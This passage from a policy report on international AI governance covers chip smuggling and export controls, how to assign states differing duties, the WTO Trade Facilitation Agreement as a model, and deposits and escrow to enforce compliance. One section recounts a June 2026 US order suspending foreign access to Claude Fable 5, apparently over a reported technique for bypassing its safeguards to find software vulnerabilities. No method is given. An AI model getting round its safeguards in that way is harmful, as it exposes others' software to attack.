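Estimates of smuggling have risen. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant", while Scher and colleagues later estimated that at least 100,000 H100s had been smuggled to China alone. According to The National (2025), Sacks argued that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that inspectors could easily check whether it was still in place. That is true of a large data centre that admits inspectors. But 100,000 H100s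 fit into 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, which traders can send through many ports, and an excluded state would need far fewer chips than China.

Suppliers may also disagree about whom to exclude. A buyer needs every link in the supply chain, so in principle one determined supplier can block a sale the others want. In practice the United States has set most of the rules, and it has loosened them for its own reasons. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips bound for China. Disagreement over chip-making machines would do more lasting damage, because selling them to China could help create a rival supplier, and exclusion only works if there isn't one.

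Buyers prepare for exclusion even when they have access. Leber and colleagues note that MGX has put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral, which suggests an interest in technology that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Each threat of exclusion gives governments another reason to make such investments, so using exclusion often could make it less effective.

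### Rules that other countries wrote

Exclusion pressures countries to obey rules they may have had no part in writing. Belfield acknowledges that critics could attack his agreement, like the NPT, for creating two classes of state. He expects the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their chips. The Financial Action Task Force has the same weakness, since its members judge more than 150 countries that have no vote.

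Supporters can answer that an excluded state is free to comply and buy chips again, and that countries an uncontrolled model might harm are entitled not to help build it. This answer is strong if an independent body applies the same test to everyone, but it fails if a supplier can waive the test for a friendly state, as could happen if Washington treated certification the way it treated Emirati licences. Trager and colleagues would give non-frontier states seats on the certifying organisation's board and try to prevent political uses of certification. That would make refusal harder to defend, though the states with the largest markets could still ignore the board.

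### Which states could exclusion move?

States that host data centres are the most promising targets. They need a steady supply of new chips and have few other sellers to turn to, and G42's break with Huawei shows that a host will give up valuable relationships to keep buying. Exclusion could probably persuade these states to accept registers and inspections without payment, provided the United States and China imposed the same terms and did not waive them in return for help in a war. A ban on large training runs would be harder to obtain, because it would remove part of the business for which the hosts wanted the chips.

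Chip-supply states differ from other states because the coalition needs them to carry out the threat. The United States has some leverage over the Netherlands, because ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, but a serious dispute between them would stop production for everyone. The supply states will need to agree to the policy and may want compensation for lost sales.

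Denying chips and markets to ambitious AI developers such as India, Brazil and France would be powerful but risky. India wants chips and foreign customers, but it could retaliate by closing its own market, where American companies have hundreds of millions of users they want to keep. France could seek support from the rest of the EU. The threat of exclusion might persuade these countries to sign up to modest duties, but a long-lasting limit on training would probably also require giving them a vote on changes to the limit.

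Denying chips and markets would have almost no effect on Malawi or Laos, which buy few advanced chips and sell little that depends on AI. Their governments may be willing to stop smugglers but lack trained customs officers, and losing trade would not help them train more.

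## How could duties and payments be arranged so that states keep to them?

A country with few AI chips and no trained customs officers needs time and help before it can control the chip trade. A country with a very large data centre can hire staff within months, and other members will want inspectors there at once. An agreement that treats these countries differently needs a test to tell them apart, and the test must still work if the first country builds a large data centre.

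### Four ways to sort states

The most familiar way to differentiate states' duties is by national income. The World Bank updates its income groups every July, so they are less rigid than the Kyoto Protocol's fixed lists, but income is a poor basis for assigning AI duties. China's average income in 2024 was about $13,700, just below the bank's threshold for high-income countries, so a rule based on that threshold would have given a frontier AI state lighter duties. Malaysia would also have qualified, and developers could have used it as a haven from stricter rules elsewhere.

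Countries can also be slow to move between income-based groups. Bhutan first met the UN's criteria for leaving the group of least developed countries in 2015 but did not leave until December 2023. The delay protects poor countries from losing aid after a few good years, but a company could build several data centres in that time.

Sorting states by AI capability is closer to CBDR, because states with the most advanced developers create most of the danger. But capability is hard to measure. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 index of AI preparedness put Denmark above the United States and well above China, because it measures factors such as skills, regulation and digital infrastructure. Each country's best model would be a more relevant measure, but a government could keep that model secret to stay in a lower group. A developer could also move to a country with no AI industry, whose ranking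 would rise only after the model was finished.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. Building permits and grid connections also reveal a large data centre a year or more before its chips arrive, which leaves time for heavier duties to begin. The chip limit that triggers these duties would have to apply to each cluster as well as to each country. If it applied only to national totals and stood at 100,000 H100s, a company could put 90,000 in each of two countries without triggering heavier duties in either, and each cluster could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. Host countries might also object to bearing heavier duties because of foreign tenants in their data centres.

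Any fixed threshold gives countries a reason to stay just below it. If inspections costing $5 million a year began at 10,000 chips, a country hosting 9,900 might stop buying chips or stop reporting them. Inspections that increased gradually with the number of chips would remove most of that incentive.

A rule that restricts an activity can apply to every country, so it doesn't require sorting countries into groups with different duties. A ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval would bind Malawi and the United States equally, but it would have almost no effect on Malawi unless somebody tried to train a large model there. No country could legally become a haven for unapproved training, and none would need new duties under the ban as its AI industry grew, although a weak government might still fail to enforce it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications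 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that most goals of AI security require some assurance that everyone who matters follows the same norms. That is a good reason not to exempt any country from the ban itself.

A training limit that binds every state equally could still seem unfair, because it would protect the frontier states' lead. India could object to it as it did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The complaint would be weaker if the frontier states also stopped advancing and other countries had a vote on changing the limit.

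| Basis | Havens | States that outgrow their group | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | Middle-income hosts get lighter duties | They may move up years too late | Rich states with little AI bear heavy duties |
| AI capability | Developers can move to less capable states | Others may notice too late | Governments dispute the rankings |
| Compute hosted | Few, if the limit also covers each cluster | Construction gives early warning | Hosts answer for foreign tenants |
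| Activity | Only where enforcement is weak | No groups to outgrow | The leaders keep their lead |

Duties and payments work best when each is tied to a different measure. An agreement could base the training ban on a state's activity, inspections on how much compute it hosts, and financial help on its income. A poor country with a large data centre would then receive both financial help and inspections, while a rich country with a similar data centre would receive only inspections.

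States would be slow to give up lighter duties voluntarily. Countries declare their own developing status at the WTO. In 2019 Brazil agreed to begin giving up special treatment in future WTO negotiations, and the United States supported its bid to join the OECD. South Korea made a similar promise that year, also under American pressure, and China followed in 2025. But South Korea and China kept their benefits under existing agreements.

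### The treaty that let countries choose their own dates

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017, requires members to make customs procedures faster and clearer, for example by publishing their rules and telling importers in advance how they will classify goods. Rich members had to apply the whole treaty immediately, while developing countries could set much of their own timetable by sorting its measures into three categories.

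Category A duties began when the treaty took effect, or a year later for the least developed countries. Category B duties begin on a later date that the country chooses. Category C duties also begin later, but only after the country has received help to carry them out. Donors promise to arrange this help, but the treaty does not set an amount.

A country that expects to miss the date for a measure must warn the other members. It can then take up to 18 more months without their approval, or three years if it is among the least developed. If it still lacks the capacity and the members refuse a further extension, five independent experts examine its case. During that review, other members cannot bring a trade dispute against it over the measure.

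Steinbach and Zurita (2025) call this an "à la carte" approach and cite an earlier study that found richer countries committed to more measures within the first year. Countries' own choices therefore produced some of the differentiation that an income-based list would have imposed.

Fibre2Fashion's *Total number of TFA ratifications stands at 162* (2026) reports that 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified the Trade Facilitation Agreement by March 2026. tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement* gives an early count, in which commitments already in effect covered 59.1% of the treaty for developing countries and 21.6% for the least developed. By March 2026, the figure for both groups together was 83.7%. The overall rate has since reached 89.6%, according to the WTO's *Implementation commitments by grouping (developed, developing and LDC Members)*.

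These figures come from countries' own notifications and mostly reflect which duties have fallen due, so they could rise as deadlines pass even if customs offices had changed little. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation* reports that 23 members had carried out around 160 measures ahead of schedule, which is somewhat better evidence of effort.

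There is also some evidence that the treaty increased trade. *Trade and Welfare Effects of the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* (Beverelli, Gourevich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the treaty raised world trade by 1.17% and agricultural trade by 5%. The increase came mainly from trade between developing countries that had made commitments.

The hardest duties are taking much longer. About a third of all Category C (aid-dependent) measures are due between 2026 and 2030. In the WTO database, the commitments Kenya had in effect in 2026 covered only 43.7% of the treaty. Its last aid-dependent duties begin in 2033, and according to the WTO, Samoa's begin in December 2040. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* reports that several delegations at a June 2026 meeting asked for continued funding for the treaty's aid facility.

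This model would suit chip registers, customs controls and incident reporting in an AI agreement. A small ministry could start with the duties it can manage, and donors could see where it needs help. But faster customs procedures benefit the country that introduces them, so governments had reasons to carry out the treaty even without payment. A country that hosts data centres has no comparable reason to ban profitable training. If it could choose when the ban starts, it might choose 2040 and serve as a haven for that training until then.

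### A framework with three measures

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, takes a broader approach to differentiation. It would assign responsibilities according to each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work.

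Under the framework, technologically leading developers would remain responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and the people and countries affected would have a right to supervise them. According to the framework, developing countries now carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence over the rules. Its precedents are CBDR and the WTO's special treatment of developing countries.

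It does not explain how to measure or weigh its three criteria, and a country can score high on one and low on another. Suppose a poor country scores 0.2 for development, 0.8 for technology and 0.4 for governance, while a rich country with little AI scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. If an agreement averaged the scores, the rich country would get heavier duties (0.67 against 0.47), even though the poor one is more able to train a dangerous model. Using each score for a different purpose would avoid this. Technological capacity could determine safety duties, governance could determine how much time a ministry gets to carry them out, and development could determine financial help.

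The framework also warns that a regulatory gap in one country can endanger everyone. This limits how much duties can differ between states, but the framework doesn't specify which duties must be the same for all.

The framework's main financial incentive is debt relief for countries that meet development targets agreed in advance. These targets concern technological capacity, not restraint, so a country could have some of its debt cancelled for building a large data centre. The framework would also regularly assess countries' participation and publicise violations, partly to discourage countries from leaving. A bad assessment might embarrass a small country that depends on foreign investors, but the American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement suggest that such an assessment would have little effect on a frontier state.

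### Why either side may cheat

A state paid in full at signature may not comply, but if it has to comply before being paid, the donor can withhold the money once it has what it wanted. The donor is most tempted to do this when the recipient does something irreversible, such as dismantling a large cluster. With inspections, the donor has a reason to keep paying because it needs access again the following year.

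A frontier state with a decisive lead in AI would also have little to fear from breaking its promises. A rival that had paused its own programme without dismantling it could at least restart it in response, though it could also do so for less defensible reasons. Most non-frontier states have no paused programme to restart. They could expel inspectors or stop controlling chip resale, but that might worry a frontier state much less once its lead was secure.

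Benefits that are easy to withdraw also put the recipient at risk. For example, the supplier of a hosted model can cut off a state that has kept all its promises as easily as one that has cheated.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Access to a hosted model can disappear quickly, as American policy towards the AI developer Anthropic showed. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

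Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and find software vulnerabilities. It disagreed with the decision but complied. It disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models remained available.

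Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to Mythos for its other partners, including foreign ones.

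The United States had not promised other countries access to either model, so it did not break a treaty promise. The government also had a security reason for acting, although the company disputed how serious the problem was. But a treaty member that had accepted inspections in return for access to Fable would have lost that access for almost three weeks despite doing nothing wrong. A contract with the company would not have protected it either, because an order from Washington would have overridden the contract.

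American law and policy offer little guidance on when this might happen again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export-control law is an awkward fit for such a case. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

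In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models before release but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) lists as unanswered whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until this is answered, American negotiators can hardly make a convincing promise to give those governments access.

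A safety agreement would still need a way to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. It could protect recipients by guaranteeing access to an older model during any suspension, requiring written reasons within a few days, and paying cash if the suspension lasted more than a month. The guarantee would have been fairly easy to honour in June, because Anthropic's older models never went offline.

### Making promises harder to break

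Paying in stages limits what either side can gain by cheating, but the incentive to comply weakens as the last payment approaches. Suppose a host can earn G from a prohibited training run. It has n years of payments left, each worth A after the cost of its duties, and a deposit of B. If inspectors have a chance q of catching it, and it would then lose the deposit and all remaining payments, it has no financial reason to cheat as long as

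q × (nA + B) ≥ G.

Suppose the host would gain $50 million by cheating (G), receives $10 million a year (A) and has an 80% chance of being caught (q). With ten years of payments left and no deposit, cheating would cost it an expected $80 million, so it complies. With six years left, the expected loss is only $48 million, less than the gain, so it cheats. A deposit of $52.5 million would be just enough to deter it even with one payment left. The deposit would have to stay in place for some time after the last payment, because otherwise the host could wait to get it back and then cheat.

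A third party can hold deposits so that neither side can take the money on its own. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England. The bank released the money after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran. Under an AI agreement, a third party could likewise release payments when inspectors certify compliance.

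Having a third party hold the money protects the recipient only if the third party is independent of the donor. In September 2023, about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue moved from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could spend it on humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to block Iran's access. A small state might therefore want the money held in a country that does not depend on the donor for security.

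Joint control of a fund can prevent donors from changing the conditions after recipients have complied. The ozone fund's voting rules give donors and recipients each a veto, but an AI agreement must also settle whether payments continue when the two groups disagree. Recipients can protect a member that cheats if payments continue until both groups agree to stop them, while donors can delay payments indefinitely if both must agree to resume them. One compromise would suspend payment for 60 days when inspectors find a serious breach, and then resume it unless both groups vote to extend the suspension.

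A similar arrangement might one day work for chips. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a built-in processor that can report or restrict how owners use the chips. If two rival blocs didn't trust each other's designs, each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Countries outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

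The choice of default also affects who can shut down a chip. If a chip needed permission from both Washington and Beijing to keep running, either could switch it off. If it kept running until both ordered it to stop, the owner would be protected if one government changed its mind, but either government could also shield an ally that cheated by refusing to give the order.

Donors can still withhold money from a jointly controlled fund. Climate donors have often paid late when they had to approve each contribution, so automatic contributions would help. Under an international scheme for compensating victims of oil spills, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay contributions based on how much they receive. A treaty could similarly charge buyers of AI chips. If sales were $300 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $3 billion, as much as the UN hopes to raise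 for its AI fund.

Congress would have to approve a levy on American companies and could later repeal it. Revenue from the levy would fall if chip sales slumped or if the agreement succeeded in slowing the construction of data centres. The fund would need reserves to keep paying for inspections in those years.

Payment for verified results gives donors more confidence only if inspectors can detect cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of new chips for hidden changes. If someone slipped n altered chips into production and inspectors tested a share p of the output, the chance of testing at least one altered chip would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

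| Altered chips | Inspectors test 1 in 1,000 | Inspectors test 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Sampling chips works well for detecting large-scale tampering, but much less well for detecting a few altered chips, which could be enough to steal a model. It also would not find an undeclared data centre. Payments should therefore depend on things inspectors can check, such as an accurate register or a successful visit, rather than on a certificate that no secret data centre exists, which inspectors could not verify.

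### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below combines these arrangements for three invented states. Its numbers and those in the rest of this section are illustrative. The host is a rich country that rents computing power to foreign companies, the large user has ambitious developers of its own, and the low-income state has almost no AI infrastructure. The United States and China accept the same training limit and inspections from the first day.

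| | Data-centre host | Large user | Low-income state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at signature, in H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 40,000 | 50 |
| Ban on unapproved training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Register of clusters above 1,000 chips | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 36, or the first building permit for such a cluster |
| Inspections | 12 a year from month 6 | 4 a year from month 12 | Before any such cluster starts running |
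| Controls on chip resale | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 36, if the promised help has arrived |
| Support | Licences to buy 100,000 chips a year, in four batches | Cluster time worth $50 million a year and a vote on the training limit | $3 million a year for five years |
| Security against a breach | Deposit of $300 million | Future cluster time and chip licences | Later payments |

The training ban starts on the same day everywhere, because any state that started later would become a haven for training. Other duties start later in states with fewer chips and officials. Only the low-income state receives cash, because the other two want chips or influence more than money.

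Suppose that in month 20 the low-income state approves a data centre with 20,000 chips, enough to reach the training limit in about two weeks. The building permit makes the register due earlier, and inspectors visit before the operator turns the chips on. The state keeps its $3 million a year for the full five years, so it has no financial reason to hide the project. If donors pay more than 90 days late, it can postpone its resale controls by the same length of time, but it can't postpone the ban or the inspections. Supporting 50 such states would cost $150 million a year, less than the ozone fund's new budget of about $232 million a year.

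A company in the large user state might exceed the training limit without the government's knowledge. The government then has 30 days to stop the work, secure the model's weights and penalise the company. If it does, the state keeps its benefits, because punishing honest enforcement would encourage governments to hide violations. If it refuses, the state loses its cluster time and chip licences for a year. It can still vote on the training limit, but not on its own case.

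The host would need a stronger deterrent. Suppose a prohibited run would earn it $400 million, and losing a year's chip licences would cost it $300 million in profit. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $240 million. Adding a $300 million deposit, which the host would lose if caught, would raise that to $480 million. Inspectors would suspend the next batch of chips as soon as they found strong evidence, and the host would have 60 days to answer before losing its deposit.

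The suppliers also keep $300 million in the same account. If they cancel a batch without a finding from the inspectors, the host receives $75 million, its expected profit from those chips. That payment would compensate the host, but it is too small to stop the United States or China from cancelling. The host could also suspend its resale controls until deliveries resumed, but the training ban and inspections would stay in force.
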